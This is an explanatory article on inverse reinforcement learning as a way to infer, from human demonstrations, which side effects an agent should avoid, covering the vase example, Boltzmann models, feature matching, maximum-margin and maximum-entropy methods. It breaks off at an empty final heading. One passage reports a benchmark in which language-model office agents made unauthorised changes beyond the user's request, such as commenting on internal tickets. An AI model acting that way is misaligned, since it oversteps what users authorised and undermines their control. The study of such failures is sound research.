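# Inverse reinforcement learning for AI safety: inferring from human behaviour what an agent should avoid

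## Side effects and the idea of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. AI safety researchers took up IRL because a written reward function always omits something, and an agent that maximises it may damage what was left out.

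A *side effect* is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings but that its task does not require. Most side effects are harmless, such as the slight warming of the air when a robot crosses a room. The difficulty is getting an agent to avoid the side effects that people mind when nobody has told it which ones those are.

### A vase in the way

The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), which set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. A cleaning robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, so a whole vase and a broken vase score the same. If the way through the vase is even slightly quicker, the robot will probably knock it over. Better training does not help, because a robot that has learned its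 reward function perfectly will break the vase every time.

A penalty for breaking the vase protects only that vase. A room holds many kinds of "vase", as Amodei and colleagues put it, and the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. A designer can only penalise what they think of beforehand, and the agent's search for quick routes will turn up methods nobody thought of. The designer must also set the size of each penalty, deciding, for example, how many seconds of delay a scuffed wall is worth. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) called writing out all such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle".

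They also turned the problem into a small grid puzzle. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 point for every step. A box blocks the way. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box down, but then it cannot move the box back. If it pushes the box to the right, the route is longer but the agent can still move the box back. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up stuck against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Two deep reinforcement learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither algorithm has any way to deal with the problem, so the result is better read as a demonstration of the problem than as a new finding.

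The same gap appears in language-model agents that handle office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both of which have newer successors), on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In a typical failure, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent does so but also comments on a linked internal ticket. Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the user's goal. Both figures depend heavily on ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark counts any action before a clarifying question as a violation and the goal condition is trivially true. A fairer comparison with the vase example is the 156 unambiguous tasks, where 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

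A language model following an instruction is not maximising a reward that somebody wrote for that task, so the cause is not quite the same. But the benchmark does show how much work a complete specification takes. Counting violations required stating, for every task, which objects the agent could edit, which fields it could change and whether it could notify anyone. That is feasible for 201 tasks, but nobody will do it for everything a person might ask of an assistant.

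Some remedies add an impact penalty, which reduces an agent's reward when it changes the environment, regardless of what people want. IRL instead tries to infer what people want from their behaviour. Amodei and colleagues observed that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it, which suggests that the agent should learn what people care about.

### The problem in symbols

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models a task using a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state, the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward,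 often with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step.

A *feature* is a measured property of a state or action, such as the number of vases that break. Most of the classic work assumes a *linear reward*, in which each feature $\phi_i$ gets a weight $w_i$:

$$R_w(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

The total reward for a trajectory is then the weights times the summed features. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still scores trajectories this way, using discounted feature totals.

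IRL takes a set of *demonstrations* (trajectories produced by a person or another demonstrator) and an MDP with no reward function, and returns a reward function under which the demonstrations are optimal or nearly optimal. If the reward is linear, only its weights are unknown. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a version that looks for the weights that best explain the expert's behaviour. The agent then trains a policy on the recovered reward.

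Inferring a reward from behaviour departs from the field's habit of taking the objective as given. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley working on misspecified objectives, said in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018) that the mathematics of MDPs starts with an objective from outside the model. He thought this was a fine way to make progress, but said it had "put blinders on the field" about getting the objective right.

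Learning a reward function can help an agent adapt to changes that copying a person's actions would not prepare it for. If somebody moves the vase to the other side of the room, an agent that has memorised the person's turns will walk round an empty patch of floor and may then hit the vase, whereas one that has learned a negative weight on broken vases can plan a new route. Hadfield-Menell described IRL in these terms, as a way of modelling behaviour that assumes the person has a goal, and so generalises to new environments differently from plain imitation.

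However, the reward function can only capture what its features measure. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that IRL methods typically rely on a set of features that someone has defined beforehand. The designer no longer has to set a penalty for every "vase", but in the basic method still has to think of each one. If "vases broken" is not among the features, no number of demonstrations can give it a weight.

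### What a detour is evidence of

The central argument of IRL for side effects is one that people make about each other all the time:

1. The person could have taken the short way.
2. By every cost the observer already knew about, the short way was better.
3. The person went round instead.
4. So the person probably cares about something that lay on the short way.

To put numbers on it, an agent needs a rule for how often people choose the better option. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*: people pick better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. If $C$ is the set of options and $R(c)$ the total reward of option $c$, then

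$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R(c'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and at large $\beta$ the person almost always picks the best option. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derived the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the fewest assumptions, for a person whose choices are on average within some margin of the best.

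Suppose the path through the vase takes 4 steps and the path around it takes 6. Each step has a reward of −1, and $\beta$ is 1. The agent considers two hypotheses about the weight of a broken vase. It is either 0, meaning the person does not care, or −5.

If the weight is 0, the short way is worth −4 and the detour −6, so the probability of the detour is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4})$, or about 0.12. If the weight is −5, the short way is worth −9 and the detour still −6, so the probability rises to $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-9})$, or about 0.95. A person who cares about the vase is therefore roughly eight times as likely to take the detour as one who doesn't.

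Using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its prior probability for each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Starting from even odds, one detour raises the probability of the "−5" hypothesis to about 0.89, and a second raises it to about 0.98. The agent makes these updates without anyone mentioning the vase or the designer writing a penalty for it.

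The robot's route then depends on how it plans. Suppose it maximises expected reward and gives probability $p$ to the weight −5. The short way carries a penalty of 4 for its steps plus an expected $5p$ for the vase, against 6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour when $p$ exceeds 0.4. With a prior of 50%, it does this before seeing any demonstration, so the prior alone can determine its route. With a prior of 10%, it would drive through the vase, but observing one detour raises $p$ to about 0.47, which is enough to make it take the detour.

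The example also shows where the inference can fail. With $\beta = 0.1$, which describes a person who chooses almost at random, the same detour moves even odds only to a probability of 0.56. If a locked door blocked the short way, the detour gives no evidence about the person's preferences, but an agent that does not know about the lock will update as if the person had chosen the detour freely. The detour is also weak evidence of *how much* the person cares, because any weight below −2 makes it the better choice, and a weight of −50 predicts it about as well as −5 does.

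Two general difficulties lie behind these failures and recur throughout the subject. First, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so demonstrations alone do not settle which one the person has. Second, the inference depends on a model of the person, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that identifying the reward correctly requires that model to be correct.

### Where a person enters the loop

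People can give a robot evidence in ways other than walking round a vase while it watches. Jeon and colleagues propose treating every kind of human feedback as a choice among options, some of them implicit, and applying the Boltzmann formula to that choice. For each kind of feedback, the agent needs information about what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the robot's trajectory.

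| What the person does | Options the agent assumes the person had | What it can infer in the room with the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the task | Every trajectory the person could have taken | The way round beats all the other routes |
| Corrects the robot with a push | Every push the person could have given | The path after this push beats the paths after other pushes |
| Answers which of two paths is better | Those two paths | The chosen path beats the other one |
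| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | Stopping here beats whatever the robot was about to do |
| Goes about daily life, and the robot sees only the resulting room | The states the person could have brought about | Somebody has probably been taking care of the vase |

How much the agent learns depends on the options the person passed over. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains a rug and a goal. The reward has three unknown weights, for staying off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. If the person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the agent can rule out every reward function in which walking on the rug is good, but it learns nothing about the goal. A full demonstration rules out more, because the person also passed over paths that never reached the goal. A correction, in which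 the person pushes the agent onto a different path, falls in between. The agent learns about the rug but not the goal, because every path the push could have produced ends at the goal.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as standalone feedback that is supposed to show the best behaviour, and a correction as an improvement on an imperfect trajectory of the agent's. Corrections can take less effort, because the person only has to react to what is wrong. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person can correct the robot by pushing it, as in earlier work, or by rearranging the scene.

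These methods differ from a more familiar safeguard, in which a person approves each action before the agent takes it. In the simplest version, each approval covers only one action, so the person's workload grows with the agent's activity. In a 2016 discussion of safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent may take too many actions for people to check, or act too fast for people to judge.

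Data from current products partly support this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, and interprets this as a sign that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces those prompts, and it grants that most of them probably concern safe, routine commands. Attentive users would approve most of those too, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are reviewing carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws a similar conclusion on broader grounds, describing per-action oversight as "already showing strain". It also reports that experienced users approve automatically more often but interrupt their agents more often too, which matters for IRL.

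An agent could learn a reward from being interrupted. If a person stops a robot just before it reaches a vase, an approval system has prevented one accident. A reward learner can treat the same interruption as evidence about vases in general and apply it later in another room. However, its conclusion may be wrong, and nobody may be watching when it acts on that conclusion. Approval at least stops the action in question when the person is paying attention, so it seems unwise to drop approval for irreversible actions merely because an agent has a learned reward.

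### From control theory to a safety proposal

The inverse question is older than reinforcement learning. Optimal control, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft, normally starts from a performance index, a formula that scores how well a controller does, and derives the best control law from it. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), the control theorist R. E. Kalman posed the reverse problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses. Even in this simple case, more than one performance index may fit the same control law.

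A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the question to human behaviour in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They complained that engineers were choosing performance indices by trial and error until the result looked good, so that defining "optimal" mathematically had become an obligation the system engineer "can only imperfectly fulfill". The same complaint could be made about today's reward functions. Obermayer and Muckler proposed to assume instead that a trained human operator is already performing optimally, and to compute what that operator is optimising. They also saw that the problem is trivial without restrictions, since a suitable loss function can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one. Their data, from existing mathematical models of human operators, were inconclusive.

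Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng supplied algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which Ng and Russell called "degeneracy" and treated as a key issue. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their motives were not safety but modelling how humans and animals learn and obtaining a reward function for building an agent that behaves successfully in a particular domain.

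*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* explicitly links IRL to side effects. Amodei and colleagues reasoned that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding harm to the interests of others, so an agent should try to understand the other agents around it, including people. They named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals, as one approach. They also described two other uses for IRL. Demonstrations could reduce the need for an agent to explore dangerously on its own. Learning a reward function from trajectories before deployment and then keeping it fixed would make it harder for the agent to tamper with, though the agent would lose the ability to correct it later.

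They wrote that "we are still a long way away from practical systems" with a model of people's interests rich enough to avoid undesired side effects in general. The early algorithms were never designed to do this. They worked in settings where somebody had already chosen a handful of features and an expert was willing to demonstrate.

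## Driving styles in a simulator: feature matching and maximum margin

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used two-minute demonstrations to teach a program to drive on a simulated highway. They chose driving because most adults can do it, but few could write down how to weigh a safe following distance against speed or a lane change. Their method builds on an earlier result by Ng and Russell about which reward functions can explain a given behaviour.

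### Every reward that fits

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose there are finitely many states, the reward $R$ depends only on the state, and $a_1$ stands for whatever action the policy takes in each state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $V$ the list of long-run values of the states under the policy. The derivation is short:

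1. The policy is optimal if switching to another action $a$ for one step never helps. The reward for the current state is the same either way, so only the next state matters, and the condition is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every state.
2. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$.
3. Substituting the second line into the first gives

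$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

If $R$ is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy. The same is true if $R$ is any other constant. If two rewards satisfy the inequality, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either.

Many rewards can still fit the policy after the trivial ones are excluded. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) showed that if any reward makes the policy strictly better than the alternatives, infinitely many do, even if rescaled copies of a reward count as one.

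Suppose a person in a two-room flat can choose the hall or the kitchen at each step, and always picks the kitchen. The inequality then reduces to $R(\text{kitchen}) \ge R(\text{hall})$. The person may love the kitchen, hate the hall, or dislike both rooms and the hall slightly more, and we can't tell which from the inequality.

To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell added two preferences of their own. The reward should make the person's action beat the next best one by as much as possible, and it should be small. With $P_a(s)$ for the row of $P_a$ that belongs to state $s$, the problem is to maximise

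$$\sum_s \min_{a\ne a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1}(s)-P_a(s))(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to the inequality above and a cap $R_{\max}$ on the size of any single reward. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that the penalty $\lambda$ pushes the reward to be non-zero in only a few states.

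In the flat, the programme gives the kitchen $+R_{\max}$ and the hall $-R_{\max}$ whenever $\lambda$ is below 2. Above 2, it returns zero for both. So the agent ends up either with a strong aversion to the hall or with no preferences at all, and the person's behaviour had no part in deciding which. The two preferences are reasonable tie-breakers, but they aren't evidence about the person. (Maximum entropy, the method of the next case, breaks the tie differently.)

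Watching for longer doesn't help either, because the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). Whether that matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) therefore catalogues the changes to a reward that leave each kind of data the same, so that they can be compared with the changes a given application can tolerate. Abbeel and Ng's application could tolerate many such changes.

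### Matching feature totals

They wanted a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator, and for that the true reward turns out to be unnecessary. The *feature expectations* of a policy $\pi$ are the average discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows it:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

If the reward is linear, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, the value of the policy is simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Now suppose the agent finds a policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$, and that the true weights $w^*$ have length at most 1. Then

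$$|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)| = |w^*\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)|$$
$$\le \lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The proof does not depend on which weights are the true ones, so the guarantee holds for all of them at once.

The algorithm for finding such a policy alternates between guessing a reward and solving for it:

1. Estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. Start with a random policy and compute its feature expectations too.
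2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin $t$.
3. If $t$ is no larger than $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, and it uses the same calculation a support vector machine uses to separate two groups of points. In each round, the weights reflect the remaining differences between the demonstrator and the agent. If the first policy crashes a lot, collisions get a negative weight, and if the next one avoids crashes by driving along the verge, then the verge gets a negative weight too.

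The algorithm returns a collection of policies, at least one of which is nearly as good as the demonstrator under the true reward. A person can look through them and pick one, or mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to $\mu_E$. The mixture satisfies the guarantee but may behave nothing like the demonstrator. For example, if a demonstrator divides their time evenly between two lanes, choosing by coin toss between a policy that always stays in the left lane and one that always stays in the right gives the same average time in each lane.

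Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features $k$. They also proved that $m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. This bound is conservative, and comes to about 19,000 demonstrations with 15 features, a discount factor of 0.99, an error of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence.

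In experiments, the agent needed far fewer demonstrations. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with rewards scattered over a few regions, it came close to the expert's performance after a handful. Three simpler methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never reached that level. The agent had to learn at most 64 reward weights, whereas copying requires knowing what to do in each of 16,384 cells.

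### Five ways to drive

The simulated car travelled at 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic, and could not brake. It could steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Of the 15 features, five recorded which lane or verge the car was on and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. A distance of zero meant a collision.

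One of the two researchers drove each style for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection. For each style, the published figures for lanes and verges add up to 1, so they are in effect shares of driving time.

| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, person | Time in collision, agent | Learned weight on collisions |
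|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer lanes further right, verge last | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice: keep right, use the verge to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty: drive on the right verge, return to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane: stay there and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

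Abbeel and Ng reported that the agent reproduced every style, but only "qualitatively", because nobody had specified a true reward to score it against. People also picked the policies after seeing them, which makes the match look somewhat better than the algorithm alone would produce. Still, a couple of minutes of driving per style was enough to teach one agent to avoid collisions without anyone setting a penalty for them, and another to seek them out.

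The weights mostly make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. The middle-lane driver ignored other cars, and the weight on collisions is close to zero. The nice driver's weights are odder, because the stated style treats both verges alike, as a last resort, but the penalty on the left verge (−0.0439) is about twelve times the penalty on the right (−0.0035). In those two minutes the driver spent 6.6% of the time on the right verge and none on the left. The algorithm seems to have mistaken a habit, or a coincidence of traffic, for a preference.

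Abbeel, Adam Coates and Ng later used apprenticeship learning to make a helicopter fly flips, rolls and loops by itself, which is the method's best-known physical application.

### Margins over whole routes

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) addressed a different practical problem. Outdoor robots plan routes over a map that gives each patch of ground a cost, and engineers were setting those costs by hand. Ratliff and colleagues wanted to learn the costs from routes a person had drawn, and then use them on new maps with other starting points and goals.

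Let $y_i$ be the route a person drew on map $i$ and $f(y)$ the feature totals of a route $y$. The method looks for the smallest weights that satisfy

$$w\cdot f(y_i)+\zeta_i \;\ge\; \max_{y}\big[\,w\cdot f(y)+L(y)\,\big]$$

where $L(y)$ measures how far the route $y$ departs from the person's, for example by counting the cells that the person did not visit. A route that strays by two cells has to score at least two points worse than the person's, and one that strays by fifty has to score fifty points worse. The slack $\zeta_i$ lets the method break this rule at a price, since people don't draw perfectly consistent routes.

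Training repeats two steps. First, an ordinary route planner finds the route $y$ that scores highest under the current weights plus a bonus $L(y)$ for differing from the person's route. The algorithm then compares the two routes' features and shifts the weights to favour the person's. If the person's route scores highest even when the other routes receive this bonus, it outscores each of them by at least $L(y)$ without it.

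In one experiment, a single example route on a satellite image taught the planner to follow roads on another part of the map. A different example on the same image taught it to plan routes hidden among the trees. In another experiment, which used laser data, Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the person's next step. It was right 70–85% of the time but produced poor routes, because a few wrong turns can spoil a route.

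The second comparison bears more directly on the difficulty of writing down penalties. A trainer who knew how the planner worked, and had already seen the cost maps learned by maximum margin planning, labelled areas of the map as low, medium or high cost. The resulting costs looked right, but the routes were significantly worse. One trainer on one data set can't establish a general rule, but the result fits the suspicion that people are better at showing a robot where to go than at assigning costs to terrain.

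Maximum margin planning uses a reward function as a convenient way to produce routes like the person's, without claiming that the person has one. The designer can also build in knowledge about side effects, either by requiring the penalty for crossing one kind of ground to be at least twice that for another, or by marking particular moves as bad so that the person's route must outscore routes that include those moves by a wider margin. But the designer again has to think of the harm in advance.

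### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire (2007) pointed out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that feature matching bounds the difference in value between the agent and the demonstrator in both directions, so the agent does almost as well as the demonstrator but also "almost as badly".

Their alternative assumes that the designer knows the *sign* of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad, and has defined the features so that more is always better. The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1. The agent chooses a policy $\psi$, possibly a random mixture, to do as well as possible against the least favourable weights:

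$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\;\min_{w\ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i=1}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big]$$

This is a zero-sum game in which an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make the agent do worst relative to the demonstrator. The value $v^*$ is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the demonstrator, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value is the same whichever player moves first. When $v^*$ is above zero, the agent does better than the demonstrator under every set of weights the opponent could pick.

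To solve the game, the algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. For the next round, it lowers the relative weight of features on which that policy outdoes the demonstrator. After the last round, it randomly picks one of the policies it has found. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's method.

Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator of their own, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

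| Demonstrator | Method | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both demonstrators' collision rates exactly. The game-theoretic version halved the fast driver's collisions. It couldn't slow down to avoid the rest, because a slower policy would score worse than the demonstrator if only speed mattered.

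With the bad driver, the algorithm did much better, but the last two rows of the table are the same. On these measures, an agent that watched two kinds of bad driving at once behaved like an agent that had seen no demonstrations. The improvement came from the designer telling the algorithm that collisions are bad. If the designer isn't sure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing that for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

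For side effects, then, the game version is useful when people already know that something is harmful but not how much it matters. It is much less useful for discovering a harm from behaviour, which was the reason for watching people.

### Good behaviour without the right reward

All these guarantees assume that the true reward depends only on the listed features. Abbeel and Ng showed that if it also depends on something else, the agent's loss is at most proportional to the size of the missing part. This bound is reassuring when the missing part is small, such as a slight preference for smooth steering.

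It is much less so for a serious harm. Suppose cyclists used the right-hand verge of the simulated highway. The nice driver would still spend 6.6% of the time on the verge, but would swerve onto it only when it was clear of cyclists. An agent could match that share and every other feature expectation on the list almost perfectly, while swerving at the wrong moments and hitting cyclists.

The agent also copies the demonstrator's bad behaviour. The middle-lane driver and the right-lane nasty driver both spent 6% of the time in collision, one through inattention and the other on purpose, and the agent reproduced both rates. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weights in each round as a classifier that separates the demonstrator from the policies found so far, with the next policy chosen to be hard to tell apart from the demonstrator. Careless habits can identify the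 demonstrator as well as careful ones, so the agent learns to reproduce both.

More recent work tries to overcome the demonstrator's mistakes by using several people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps every reward compatible with several imperfect demonstrators. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes only that the demonstrator is still learning and that their average shortfall fades over time. It proves that an observer can then learn which actions are best but has no general guarantee of recovering the reward itself.

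Knowing the best actions is enough only while the setting stays the same. If roadworks closed the right verge, the nice driver's published weights would give a moment spent hitting a car in the right lane a score of −0.0767 + 0.0318, or about −0.045, and a moment on the left verge a score of −0.044. (These scores leave out the nine other distance features, whose weights the paper does not print.) An agent that planned with these weights would be nearly indifferent between the two, and might well hit the car if dodging it took longer, even though the person's first priority was to avoid collisions. The error didn't show in the original simulator because the right verge was always available and carried almost no penalty.

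Keeping the old policy is no safer, because it can fail when a robot moves from a simulator to the real world, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) notes. A learned reward carries over better only if it is close to the person's own. Cao and colleagues showed, for one class of decision problems, that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can narrow the candidate rewards, but two minutes of driving on one stretch of highway does not provide that variety.

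## Taxi and map routes: the maximum entropy method

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. This behaviour was far more varied than two minutes of driving on one highway. The trips had different starts and destinations, but they assumed that the same preferences guided every trip.

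The model of the road network had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. Each route had 22 features, which measured the miles on each type of road, at each speed and on roads with each number of lanes, and counted the turns of each kind. Trips to different destinations were slightly different MDPs, but they shared one set of weights.

The earlier methods had trouble with real routes. People drive imperfectly and react to things a map leaves out, so there may be no reward that makes the recorded routes both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which is the goal of maximum margin planning. Feature matching can handle such routes by mixing policies, but many mixtures match equally well, and the method provides no way to choose among them.

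### Assuming as little as possible

Ziebart and colleagues described the drivers by a probability distribution over whole routes. If two routes have identical features, a distribution could match the drivers' feature totals whether it gives the routes equal probability or gives one of them zero, but nothing in the features supports favouring either route.

The *principle of maximum entropy* rules out such extra preferences. Entropy, $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Among all the distributions that match the demonstrator's feature totals, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy. Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals of a route $\tau$ and $\tilde f$ their average over the recorded routes. The solution takes three steps:

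1. Maximise the entropy subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)=\tilde f$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau)=1$. Attach a multiplier $w_i$ to each feature's constraint and a multiplier $\mu$ to the last one.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero, which gives $-\log P(\tau)-1+w\cdot f(\tau)+\mu=0$.
3. Solve for $P(\tau)$:

$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{\exp(w\cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(w\cdot f(\tau'))$$

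The multipliers act as reward weights, so a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is the Boltzmann formula from the detour calculation with $\beta=1$. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

The weights still have to come from the data. The average log probability of the recorded routes is $L(w)=w\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(w)$, and differentiating $\log Z$ gives the model's own expected feature totals. Hence

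$$\nabla L(w)=\tilde f-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid w)\,f(\tau)$$

If the drivers make fewer left turns than the model expects, the weight on left turns goes down. When the gradient reaches zero, the model's expected totals match the drivers' totals, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies and the model does as well as the drivers whatever their true weights are. If each action has only one possible outcome, $L$ has no lower peaks to get stuck on, so small steps uphill are enough to reach the maximum.

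### Two passes through the network

The gradient contains a sum over every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by sweeping through the network twice. For a trip with a known destination and certain outcomes, the procedure is:

1. **Backward pass.** Set $Z=1$ at the destination. Working backwards, compute $Z(s,a)=e^{R(s,a)}Z(s')$ for each action, where $s'$ is the state it leads to, and add these up to get $Z(s)$. Repeat until the values settle.
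2. Compute the probability of each action, $P(a\mid s)=Z(s,a)/Z(s)$.
3. **Forward pass.** Put a probability of 1 on the starting state and push it through the network according to those action probabilities, recording how much reaches each state at each step.
4. Add up the expected visits and multiply them by the features. Subtract the result from the driver's totals, move the weights by a small multiple of the difference, and start again.

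The room with the vase is small enough to work through by hand. The short way takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, and the detour takes 6. The weight per step is fixed at −1, and the weight for a broken vase starts at 0. The backward pass gives $e^{-4}$ for the short way and $e^{-6}$ for the detour, so the action probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The forward pass then gives an expected 0.88 broken vases per trip. The person took the detour and broke none, so the gradient for the vase is $0-0.88=-0.88$. A gradient step of size 1 moves the vase's weight from 0 to −0.88, which raises the probability of the detour from 0.12 to 0.25.

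If the person always takes the detour, the weight keeps falling towards minus infinity unless something, such as a penalty on large weights, stops it. This is because the model's expected number of broken vases is always above zero, so the gradient stays negative. If the person instead breaks the vase on one trip in ten, the weight settles at about −4.2. The method therefore infers the strength of an aversion from how often people make mistakes. This is a problem for the worst harms, because careful people never cause them.

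The result also depended on fixing the weight per step at −1. If both weights had been free, the same update would have raised the weight per step to +0.76, because the person walked further than the model predicted, and the agent would have inferred that the person enjoys walking. Two routes aren't enough to distinguish a dislike of breaking vases from a liking for walking. Thousands of trips between different places can at least separate the effects of features that vary independently.

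### How well it predicted the taxis

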